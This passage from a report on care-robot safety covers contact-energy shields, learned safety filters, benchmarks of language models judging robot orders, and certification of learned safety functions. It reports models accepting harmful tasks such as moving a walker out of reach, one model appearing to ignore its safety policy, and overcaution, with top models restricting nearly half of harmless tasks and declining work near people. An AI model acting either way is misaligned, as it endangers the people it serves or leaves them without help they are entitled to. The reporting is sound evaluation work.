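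The same rule would forbid dressing. The person's arm is inside the sleeve that the robot is pulling, so the person is always within reach and the robot could never move. A feeding robot would stop before the spoon reached the mouth, and the 5-centimetre margin would have the same effect. Designers could switch either rule off for the last few centimetres, but they would then need another rule to protect the person during contact.

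### Allowing contact but limiting its energy

One such rule limits contact energy. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield called SARA that permits contact if the moving part of the robot has too little kinetic energy to hurt the body part it might touch. SARA also checks reachability to work out whether the robot could trap that body part against something. The paper cites experiments in which the safe contact force was up to 20 times as high when the person could move away freely. SARA can therefore let the arm move quickly in open space and slow it down where it might trap somebody.

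A person in a wheelchair has a backrest behind them, so SARA would probably have to use the stricter limit for the chest most of the time. Its energy limits cover only the initial impact, so a separate mechanism has to handle a sustained squeeze.

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that picks small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm, where touch is hard to avoid. Besides rewarding the robot for reaching the hand, they rewarded gentle contact, smooth movement and a slower approach, and penalised forces above 50 newtons. In simulation, the robot trained with this full reward exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 52 per cent when it was rewarded only for reaching the hand.

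The real robot also had a shield based on a control barrier function, which capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules. The moving mass was 0.93 kilograms, so the cap limited its speed to about 0.80 metres per second. In 360 handovers with twelve healthy volunteers, the force on the palm never reached 10 newtons, and it stayed below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of the trials.

The cap probably explains only part of this. If the hand and gripper behave like a spring of stiffness k, an impact with energy E produces a force of up to √(2 × E × k). If the hand is resting on a table and the hand and gripper give way by one centimetre for every 250 newtons, an impact at the full 0.30 joules could reach about 122 newtons. The policy must therefore usually have slowed the gripper well before contact. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy cap keeps the force below 50 newtons, but this holds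 only if the contact is soft enough.

In a separate test, about half of the arm's reaches missed the target by more than a centimetre. Mulkana and colleagues attributed part of the error to the shield, which suppressed small corrections near the target. Some volunteers moved a hand slightly to help the robot finish, which the person in the dressing case could not do.

An energy cap also does little to protect against a slow pull. If the same gripper draws a sleeve along at 0.1 metres per second, its kinetic energy is about 0.005 joules, one-sixtieth of the cap. It would stay under the cap even as the pull on a caught thumb rose past 60 newtons. Mulkana and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to dressing and bathing, but for dressing it would also need a force limit.

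### Reducing the number of interventions

A shield that brakes often makes a robot jerky and slow, which gives people a reason to bypass the shield. Engineers could penalise the policy whenever the shield intervenes, but the right penalty is hard to find. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) reports a test of this approach in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the policy learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, and its performance collapsed.

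Checking each action for likely emergency stops before the robot began it worked better. If a stop seemed possible, the program tried random alternatives until one passed the check, or chose a safer target close to the original. In a simulated reaching task beside a person, emergency stops fell from 2.5 per cent of steps to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance. A full attempt of 400 steps would therefore have about one stop instead of ten. The original shield still checks every movement, so a bad replacement may waste time but does not make the robot less safe. Training with a Lagrange multiplier failed in this task, even after long tuning.

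### Rules that depend on meaning

For some hazards, the shield has to account for what an object is and which way it points. A knife near a person is much more dangerous if the blade points towards them. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes E2-CARE, a system that maps the room in three dimensions and labels the people, objects and parts of the robot. The system then turns rules about them into control barrier functions.

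Engineers set E2-CARE's hard limits in advance, such as staying 10 centimetres from people while cutting. A large language model adds soft limits for the situation, such as not blocking the television while feeding someone who is watching it. The controller may break a soft limit if it has to, but it never takes an action that it predicts will break a hard one. This division is sensible because a mistake by the language model may make the robot slow or annoying but cannot remove a hard limit.

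Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes and measured the share of time the robot kept to all its limits, including the soft ones.

| Task | E2-CARE | E2-CARE with perfect perception | SemanticSafe, an earlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person who is watching television | 96% | 100% | 54% |
| Bathing a person in a bathtub chair | 75% | 83% | 56% |
| Bathing a person in bed | 66% | 74% | 43% |

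Wu and colleagues give a range of 83 to 96 per cent in their text, but this leaves out bathing, where the robot has to work closest to the body. Even with perfect perception, the robot broke some limit about a quarter of the time in bed bathing, so better cameras would fix only part of the problem. SemanticSafe often invented limits that contradicted one another, and the robot then stopped because no movement satisfied them all.

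In the user study, five people aged 20 to 26 tried each scenario. When they shared a meal with a robot that was feeding them, they rated E2-CARE above a version without limits for safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction. They also rated it highly when it cut food beside them, but the study did not test a version without limits there because a robot with a knife and no limits would have been too dangerous. These ratings measure how safe the robot felt to a few young adults, so they are weak evidence about injuries to frail people.

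E2-CARE's rules can refer to distance, region, orientation and speed, but not force, so the real robot still needed a fixed force limit for the moment of contact. To put food in someone's mouth, it switched to a controller that yields when pushed, and an emergency stop acted if the force passed the preset limit.

Other systems let people state rules while the robot is in use. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a mobile robot that uses a language model to fit spoken or written instructions into prepared templates. A resident might ask it to keep away from the bed, and a conventional filter would then enforce the distance. *VLSA* describes a filter that uses an instruction and a camera image to identify which obstacles matter, then encloses them and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids. The filter can keep the ellipsoids apart, but it cannot guarantee that the system picked the right obstacles.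 It would apparently not account for the robot's elbow pressing on the person's chest, since it encloses only the gripper end of the arm.

### Shields that are themselves learned

Spilling a drink or snagging a cuff is hard to define with a formula, so researchers have trained shields from examples of failure. Such a shield usually contains a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how each action will change that code. Another network estimates how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid. If the proposed action looks too risky, a learned fallback policy takes over.

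*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a shield of this kind for a real robot arm handling an open bag of sweets. The researchers used the same shield to prevent spills when a person steered the arm and when each of two trained policies controlled it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned estimate as a barrier function, so that the shield can adjust an action instead of handing control to the fallback policy. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the shield a picture of an outcome to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses written rules instead, such as avoiding a milk box and a wine bottle, and reports tests in simulation.

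The drawback is that the safe set becomes an estimate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a learned filter can accept an action that leads to failure, and that it cannot distinguish situations that look the same in the compressed code. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) states that these filters rely on predicted futures, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. For example, a dressing robot might wrongly predict that a new kind of cuff will slide over the thumb because every cuff in its training data did.

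Extra sensors can help if a camera cannot see the hazard. Colour images, for example, do not measure heat or the tension in a sleeve. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot had to lift a pan off a hotplate before the wax in it overheated. The researchers compared a filter that used only colour images with one that also used infrared.

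A learned shield's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a network to check the actions of policies without changing the policies themselves. The share of attempts with a collision fell from 70 per cent to zero for a simulated arm reaching past obstacles, but only from 65 to 41 per cent in a large maze.

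### What the guarantee depends on

Even a shield that engineers compute from an explicit model can fail if the model, the sensing or the rule is wrong. Robots rarely know everything about their surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) tested shields for this problem in six simulated tasks. Their shield tracks every situation that fits what the robot has observed, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, if a resident could be either in bed or behind the bathroom door, the robot may drive past the door only if this would be safe in both cases.

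The table gives the average number of violations for one learning method. Each policy trained for 5,000 attempts, and an attempt could include at most one violation.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Suddenly switched off during training | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradually phased out during training | 27 | 5 |

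The violations returned when the shield was turned off, because the policy had never needed to learn to avoid some of the dangerous actions. A manufacturer should therefore not remove a shield just because the robot has committed no violations with it on.

The zeros hold only if the model includes every change that can actually happen, although its probabilities may be wrong. If it has no transition in which a person slides down in the wheelchair, the shield may permit a movement that hits them when they do. Thumm and Althoff similarly assume that people move no faster than 2 metres per second. That seems reasonable for somebody working at a table, but a resident whose legs give way could pass that speed after dropping about 20 centimetres.

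Sensing errors can also defeat a correct rule. If a camera overestimates the distance to the face by 3 centimetres, an arm with a 5-centimetre margin may come within 2 centimetres of the skin. With an error of 6 centimetres, the arm can touch the face while the shield still calculates a safe gap. Designers can add the largest expected error to the margin if they know it, but this does not help if the camera fails to detect the face. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a robot out of states labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that its vision system has recognised an object correctly.

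### A shield in the dressing case

In the dressing case, the shield could use the illustrative limit of 30 newtons as its rule and a model in which a caught cuff adds 10 newtons per centimetre of pull. If the force is already 22 newtons and the policy proposes pulling another 2 centimetres, the shield predicts 42 newtons and shortens the pull to 0.8 centimetres.

A shield can also respond better than an interlock that cuts the power, because it can make the arm ease the sleeve back and then let the policy try again. If a muscle spasm raises the force while the robot is stationary, the shield has to make the arm yield, so it cannot rely on holding the arm still.

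The interlock is still needed in case the model is wrong. If a stiff cuff adds 30 newtons per centimetre instead of 10, the 0.8-centimetre pull would raise the force from 22 to 46 newtons, but the interlock would start to stop the arm at 30. Neither mechanism can be used to tell whether 30 newtons is safe for this person's thumb.

### A shield in the night-time case

A shield that only prevents collisions could make the night-time case worse. Thumm and Althoff treat a fully stopped robot as safe, and their shield stops the robot when a person comes near. If the robot were crossing the doorway as the resident approached, such a shield might stop it there, where it would block the way out.

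A better rule would require the robot to always leave a clear path, wide enough for the walker, from the resident to the door. This depends only on positions, so a shield can check it. It also covers some kinds of confinement that "never park in a doorway" misses.

The shield would have to plan ahead to follow both rules. If the robot needs four seconds to clear the doorway and the resident walks at half a metre per second, it must start moving when the resident is at least two metres away. Otherwise it would have to either block the resident or drive close to them. The simplest solution may be to keep the robot out of doorways whenever the resident is out of bed.

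Similar rules could make the robot leave the walker within reach and call staff when the resident gets up. Rules about holding the resident are much harder to enforce. Engineers could require the robot to let go within two seconds after the resident regains their balance, but the shield would need to detect when the resident is steady. A learned classifier might estimate this from camera images, but the rule would then work only as well as the classifier.

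The clear-path rule also applies regardless of where the door leads, so a shield enforcing it would keep the way open even for a resident about to walk out onto a busy road.

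## Can a robot learn to tell which orders it should refuse?

A robot has to work out what the resident is doing and why if it is to treat a door onto a busy road differently from the door to the toilet. It has to do the same with the person giving an order. "Put the walker in the corner" is a reasonable request from someone who has just sat down to dinner and wants more room, but a night worker who is tired of a resident getting up could use the same words to confine that resident.

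Language models can use this kind of context. The best models of 2026 accept very few plainly harmful orders, but they also refuse many harmless ones. Some still cause harm when they control a real robot arm.

### How a language model directs a robot

Suppose a care worker asks a robot to tidy a resident's bedroom. A language model receives the request and images from the robot's cameras. It breaks the job into steps, such as putting a cup on a tray and moving the walker to the corner, and sends the first to a motion controller. The controller, often a vision-language-action model, turns the step into motor commands. The language model uses video to check whether the step is complete, then picks the next one.

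Google DeepMind released a system of this kind in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans and talks to people and another that moves the body. Developers give the planning model a list of tools it can call, such as a navigation program or an arm controller (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

The planning model can refuse the whole order, skip a step, ask a question or stop partway. The motion controller is poorly suited to doing any of this because it may receive only "move the walker to the corner", with no information about who needs the walker.

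Language models are less suited to decisions that depend on timing. Hansen and Xu report that their model identifies when a key event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late adds 48 millilitres to the cup. The model may be quick enough to decide whether to pour, but a faster mechanism has to stop the flow.

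### The walker in the corner

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked four chatbots to judge tasks for a robot. The International Journal of Social Robotics published the study in 2025, but the chatbots date from December 2023. The prompt described a robot with arms, controlled by a language model that would receive accurate text descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw and could talk to people. Each chatbot filled in a table with one row per task.

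In one version of the prompt, the chatbot rated only how difficult each task was, from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In the other, it also marked each task as acceptable or unacceptable. Both asked for an explanation of up to 15 words. The list had 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids, as well as ordinary ones such as making coffee and washing dishes.

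| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner without their permission, so this was Copilot's one failure in the first column. Azeem and colleagues consider the task severely harmful because it leaves the person unable to go anywhere without help, and they cite wheelchair users who compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs.

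The order does not mention any harm, so the chatbot has to infer it from what a walker is for. A force or speed limit would not help. If a 7-kilogram wheeled walker has a rolling resistance of 2 per cent of its weight, a push of about 1.4 newtons keeps it moving, which is less than a twentieth of the illustrative 30-newton limit for the sleeve. At 0.2 metres per second, the walker has only 0.14 joules of kinetic energy, and the robot never touches the resident. The robot could therefore leave someone unable to reach the toilet even if every safety function worked.

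The order is ambiguous, which partly excuses the chatbots' answers. A good care worker would probably look round to see whose walker it was, or ask. The chatbots had only one line of text and couldn't see a resident, and the table had no option for answering with a question.

The chatbots also made fewer mistakes when the prompt asked for more than a difficulty rating. They got about a fifth of the tasks wrong when they rated only difficulty, and about an eighth when they rated acceptability as well. Some answers got worse with the second prompt, though, and the researchers ran each version only once per chatbot. The chatbots are long out of date, so the counts are a poor guide to what a robot would do today. The walker is still a good test case because the harm depends on the person in the room.

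### A principle learned from cases

In an older method, described in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), the robot follows an explicit ethical principle derived from cases. Ethicists judge which of two actions is better in each case, and a program then looks for a general principle that fits their judgements. The principle refers to duties such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting the person's autonomy, and to practical ones such as keeping the robot charged.

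The robot repeats the same loop while it works. It turns its sensor readings into simple facts about the situation and fills in a table that scores each available action on each duty. It then uses the principle to determine whether one action is ethically preferable to another. As Anderson, Anderson and Berenz explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, the robot can therefore sort its actions by comparing two at a time and carry out the one at the top.

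The night-time case shows how this could work. The scores and the rule here are invented, and the scale runs from −2 to +2.

| Action | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1 | +2 |
| Call staff | +1 | +1 |
| Block the way | +1 | −2 |

Suppose the learned rule prefers an action that scores higher than the alternative on one duty and the same on the other, or at least two points higher on one and no more than one point lower on the other. The robot would then call staff rather than do nothing, because calling gains two points on preventing harm and loses one on respecting autonomy. It would also call staff rather than block the way, because blocking prevents no more harm and respects autonomy less.

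Now suppose the door opens onto a busy road and nobody can come in time. Calling staff might then score −1 on preventing harm, and blocking the way +2. Compared with calling staff, blocking gains three points on preventing harm but loses three on autonomy, and the rule does not cover that trade-off. The ethicists would have to judge a new case, but an engineer could at least see the gap in the rule.

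This openness is the method's main attraction. Anderson and colleagues point out that such principles can also help justify what a robot did. After an incident, an inspector could read the scores and the rule and find out which was wrong. The researchers ran the system on a simulated robot and a real one in an eldercare setting. This shows that the method can control a robot, but is weak evidence that residents would agree with the robot's choices.

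Producing the scores is the difficult part. Somebody has to write a program that recognises from sensor data that the resident is heading for a road, and the principle is no help if that program is wrong. The method also depends on whose judgements the cases contain. Chen, Arkin and colleagues note that people don't agree on a correct moral theory, and their *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* draws its cases from several theories. Disabled people who use care robots might well score autonomy higher than an ethicist would.

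### Robot constitutions

A language model can work with rules in ordinary English, so nobody has to convert the scene into scores. A robot constitution is a list of such rules that engineers place at the start of the model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025).

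The researchers began with harmless photographs of homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change to each photograph, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would exclude the bad ones. The researchers also turned hospital injury reports into written scenarios. Together these became the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. For example, a robot chef should not leave the kitchen with the stove on.

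The best generated constitution produced 84.3 per cent agreement with people's judgements, more than human-written rules or no constitution did. Automatically amending the rules in one constitution raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Even at 84.3 per cent, the answers differed from people's on roughly one question in six, although some of those questions are matters of taste as much as safety.

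Sermanet and colleagues argue against one universal constitution and favour rules that people can read and change to suit local law and culture. A care home could add "Never move a walking aid out of its user's reach unless the user asks." This rule covers the case that all four chatbots got wrong, and a relative or an inspector could understand it. However, only tests can show whether the model follows the rule, for example at night when the walker is half hidden behind a curtain.

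### Judging a scene

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's second benchmark, which tests models on text, images and video. The scenarios are based on American emergency-room reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from their grandmother's pill case in their mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury from a written description 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best models scored about 74 per cent when asked whether an action would make an injury more or less likely.

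Accuracy at recognising risks was lower still with video, falling 27 points below the text score for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points below it for GPT-5. The benchmark also gave models limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, then asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. A sensor in the arm can enforce a load limit, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

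Models have improved since then, and the tests have become more demanding. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks set in computer-generated scenes. Besides accepting or refusing, a model can ask a question or carry out the task with precautions. When it sees a sequence of images, it can also recover from a mistake or hand over to a person. A fully correct answer needs the right type of response, the right reason and a workable next step.

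The table gives results for single images. The last row is for a small model after Cui and colleagues trained it on 40,000 safety examples.

| Model | Fully correct | Harmful orders accepted | Harmless tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 0.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 18.0% | 1.9% |
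| Qwen3.5-4B, further trained | 52.2% | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The leading models almost never accepted a harmful order, but they restricted nearly half of the harmless tasks. These restrictions included needless questions and precautions as well as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was lower. Even so, a robot that questioned every second request would be exhausting to live with.

Safety training moved the small model in the same direction. On sequences of images, it stopped accepting harmful orders but restricted 71.9 per cent of harmless tasks. It also called for a person in 55.6 per cent of the cases where the robot could have fixed the problem itself, up from 7.1 per cent before training. Cui and colleagues describe this as a loss of appropriate autonomy, and it could easily go unnoticed if a manufacturer reported only the results for harmful orders.

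With the instruction alone and no image, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave a fully correct answer in 32.3 per cent of the single-image tasks, compared with 50.3 per cent when it had both. The wording alone is therefore enough to answer many of these tasks correctly. The walker order is harder because its wording sounds harmless, so the robot has to recognise the danger from what is in the room.

### Acting in a real room

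A robot that can recognise a hazard in a picture may not be able to steer its arm around one. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, notes that tests of written answers cover little of what happens when a machine acts. Simulators are also an imperfect test, because they can be reset after a spill, unlike a real kitchen.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. Some orders were harmful in themselves. Others were harmless, but there was a hazard on the route, such as a laptop between a cup of water and its coaster. Still others became dangerous partway through, as when a cat jumped into a laundry basket that the robot was about to drop a dumbbell into. The researchers also counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

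They then added three checks by a second, faster model, which scored the order before planning began, each action before it started, and any release or pouring before it happened. The language model and the checker received the same written safety policy. Like the semantic filters in E2-CARE, these checks judge actions by their meaning, but a learned model makes every decision. The table gives the number of real tasks out of 13, each attempted once.

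| Model | Harmful: alone | Harmful: with checks | Safe success: alone | Safe success: with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Without the checks, Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water. It also put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy. The same model accepted none of the harmful orders in EmbodiSafety. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can score well on a picture-based safety test and still act unsafely when it controls a gripper.

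The checks clearly helped, and in simulation they added less than 2 per cent to task time for the two models measured. But there were only 13 attempts, and a robot that caused harm in one task in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 13. In the much larger set of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2 per cent to zero, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9.1 to 5.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes appeared to ignore the safety policy, which is a serious problem for any method that relies on written rules.

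The four best models all failed the same two real-world tasks, even with the checks. One was to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and the other was to hand a small knife to a person. Several attempts never started, and in others the robot lifted its arm and gave up or put the knife down far from the hand. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Human-Presence Gap".

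This gap is a severe limitation for a care robot, because nearly everything it does involves a person. Hansen and Xu report it as a safety success that their model halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. That is sensible in a warehouse, but it would prevent a care robot from dressing anyone, as Thumm and Althoff's shield would.

Google DeepMind has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct robots. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a stop in an emergency, avoids giving the motion controller tasks it cannot do, and asks for help when an order is unclear. A robot given the walker order would need to do the last of these. The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), currently excludes care of this kind, because it tells users not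 to use the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare.

### What a wrong refusal costs

Azeem and colleagues counted a wrong refusal as safe, though undesirable, because the robot does nothing. This makes sense in a study of whether robots can be turned against people, but much less sense for someone who cannot move their arms and could go without a drink if the robot refuses to bring one. ChatGPT and HuggingChat, which accepted the most harmful tasks, wrongly refused none of the acceptable ones.

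Harmful orders are rare in ordinary life, so even with a low error rate, most of a robot's refusals will be wrong. Suppose a person gives a robot 100 orders a day, and one order in 1,000 is harmful. The robot refuses 99 per cent of the harmful orders and 2 per cent of the rest. Over ten days it refuses about one harmful order and 20 harmless ones, or about two harmless orders a day. A non-disabled person could do the refused task themselves, but the robot's user has to wait for a carer, and the order may have been for water, a painkiller or help to the toilet.

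The robot that causes the least harm can also be the least useful. Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, in simulation. It caused no harm in 39 runs but completed only 28.2 per cent of them safely. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not carry out even a safe order to set down a plate. Some people will stop mentioning their allergies if they learn that doing so makes the robot stop working.

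A refusal can even have the effect the ban was meant to prevent. A robot that has learned to avoid falls may decline to bring a walker to a resident who often falls, which leaves the resident just as stuck as if the robot had taken the walker away. In both cases the robot has decided that the resident should stay put, and the dignity of risk applies equally.

A robot may also make more errors with some users than with others. In another part of their study, Azeem and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about how far a robot should trust a person it works with. The model assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. Newer models may not have this bias, but manufacturers should check for it, because a robot that gives less weight to a user's orders because of a disability is of little use to the people it is meant to help.

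Asking a question is usually better than refusing. Most people can answer "Is this your walker, and will you need it tonight?" in a few seconds, but someone who spells out words with eye movements may need a minute, so even questions should be rare. When a competent adult gives an order that mainly affects themselves, it seems right in most cases for the robot to warn them and then obey. The robot should be more suspicious of an order that would affect someone else, such as moving another person's walker.

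### Context against consistency

The best argument for learned judgement is that nothing else can detect these differences. In the knife-drawer example, the carer's movements are the same whether stepping in is right or wrong. Current models do use such information. In one of the two-part tasks in *LEASH*, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the user then asks the robot to put the pan in their hands. A force sensor would detect nothing wrong with handing over the hot pan. Apart from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, which often failed to follow instructions, the models made only two mistakes caused by forgetting something from earlier in a task.

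The argument against relying on a model to refuse orders is that nobody can be sure it will make the same judgement tomorrow. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports 40 test sessions, mostly in text, in which four language models directed a humanoid beside people. The robot's safety depended on the model family, even under the same rules, and only one of the four models consistently matched its response to the seriousness of the situation. A manufacturer that switches to a newer model may therefore change how the robot treats its user, even if its written rules stay the same. The study tested only numerical thresholds and left rules such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" for later work.

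People can also circumvent a language model's refusals, so a refusal is weak protection against somebody who intends harm.

A language model is harder to audit than the older case-based method. An inspector can read the Andersons' principle and work out by hand what the robot should have done. With a language model, the inspector can read the constitution and the log of decisions, but can't see how the model got from one to the other. Zhu and colleagues' checker records each order and action it approved, which helps an inspector establish where a failure occurred, but not why a dangerous movement was scored as safe.

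The practical alternative is to audit behaviour. Cui and colleagues often pair one scene with several instructions, which tests whether a model responds to a change in the words. A test for care robots should also keep the order the same and change the scene. The robot would hear "put the walker in the corner" from the walker's owner at dinner, from a night worker beside an occupied bed, and from a cleaner in an empty room. It should obey the owner and the cleaner, and question or refuse the night worker. The tester should count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, since a robot that refused all three orders would never confine anyone this way but would fail the owner and the cleaner.

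## May a learned component serve as the safety function?

Testing a robot with a few versions of one command can expose bad judgement, but it takes far more testing to show that a learned component fails rarely enough to serve as a safety function. The EU's new machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, will allow learned safety functions but require an outside body to assess them.

### Proof by testing

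Suppose a dressing robot has a trained network that is meant to notice a caught cuff and stop the pull. The manufacturer wants to show that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, which is the boundary between performance levels c and d. If failures come at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT)

For 95 per cent confidence, a network that fails on average once in a million hours must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The expected number of failures, λT, must therefore be about 3, which requires about three million hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take 125 days. If the network failed once during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days. Showing that the network meets the threshold for level e would take 30 million hours without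 a failure, or nearly three and a half years with the same fleet.

The figure of 125 days is optimistic because it assumes that each robot dresses people 24 hours a day. At one hour a day, the same fleet would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The calculation also assumes that the people and clothes in the test resemble those the robots will encounter in use, and that observers notice every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the test has to be twice as long.

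Staging the snags in a laboratory would be quicker. If a robot handles eight garments an hour and a cuff catches on one in ten, three million hours of dressing contain 2.4 million snags. Ten rigs that each produced a snag every ten seconds could produce that many in 28 days. But the staged snags would have to vary as much as real ones, and an artificial arm does not flinch or stiffen as a person's can.

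Retraining can reset the count of test hours to zero because the new network may behave differently from the one tested. If the manufacturer updates the network every 30 days, 1,000 robots running day and night collect only 720,000 hours between updates. With no failures, that supports a failure rate of about 4 per million hours, which is level b. A separate cuff detector that the update doesn't change could keep its accumulated hours, but only if it still faces the same situations. If the updated policy pulls faster, the old hours may be weak evidence of how the detector handles the new snags.

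### Proof by analysing the parts

A simple interlock can reach the same performance level without a long trial of the whole device. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 1* (2023) bases that level on the interlock's architecture, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, how many faults its self-tests find, and how likely one cause is to disable both channels.

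Suppose the force sensor fails dangerously once in 300 years on average, the processor once in 200 and the power switch once in 150. If any one of these failures disables the channel, the rates add up:

1/300 + 1/200 + 1/150 = 0.015 failures a year

This is one failure in about 67 years, or 1.7 per million hours, which falls within level c. Adding a second channel, with the same daily self-test and the same share of failures common to both channels as in the earlier force interlock, lowers the rate to about 0.034 per million hours. That is almost 30 times lower than the target of one per million hours.

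The figures for the parts are invented, but manufacturers can get real ones from tests. A neural network's numerical settings, by contrast, do not wear out, and none has a failure rate of its own.

An interlock's ordinary software has no meaningful failure rate either, so the comparison is slightly biased against networks. ISO covers software separately, with requirements for how engineers design and check it. These requirements work for a rule such as "cut the power above 30 newtons", because a reviewer can compare the program with the rule. But nobody can write "stop when the cuff has caught" as an exact rule about camera pixels, so a reviewer has nothing precise to compare the network with.

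### What functional-safety guidance offers

Functional safety standards cover how reliably safety functions work. DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of Germany's statutory accident insurers, found no concrete requirements for AI in three of them, ISO 13849, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508. Intertek (2025) explains that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 were designed for defined, traceable and repeatable behaviour, not for "non-deterministic logic". The phrase is a little misleading, because a network whose settings no longer change can give the same output every time for the same input. The difficulty is that engineers cannot list all the inputs it will receive.

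The first international guidance on the subject was the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three groups by how well engineers can check it. Engineers can review the first group under existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no adequate set of methods is available for the third. A short decision tree might belong to the first group, while a large vision-language-action model would probably belong to the third.

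A technical report only provides information, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. The TS 22440 series is meant to go further. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for the guidance part, keeps the report's uses of AI, including conventional functions around a learned system. BSI says the new work includes specific details on machine learning. Worked examples would probably help robot manufacturers most, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to contain them, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

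### A learned part inside a conventional monitor

A manufacturer can benefit from a learned component without relying on it for safety. DGUV Forum, the German accident insurers' journal, says that certifying AI for machine protection is complex, but that AI assistance systems can already help protect workers without a rigorous proof of safety.

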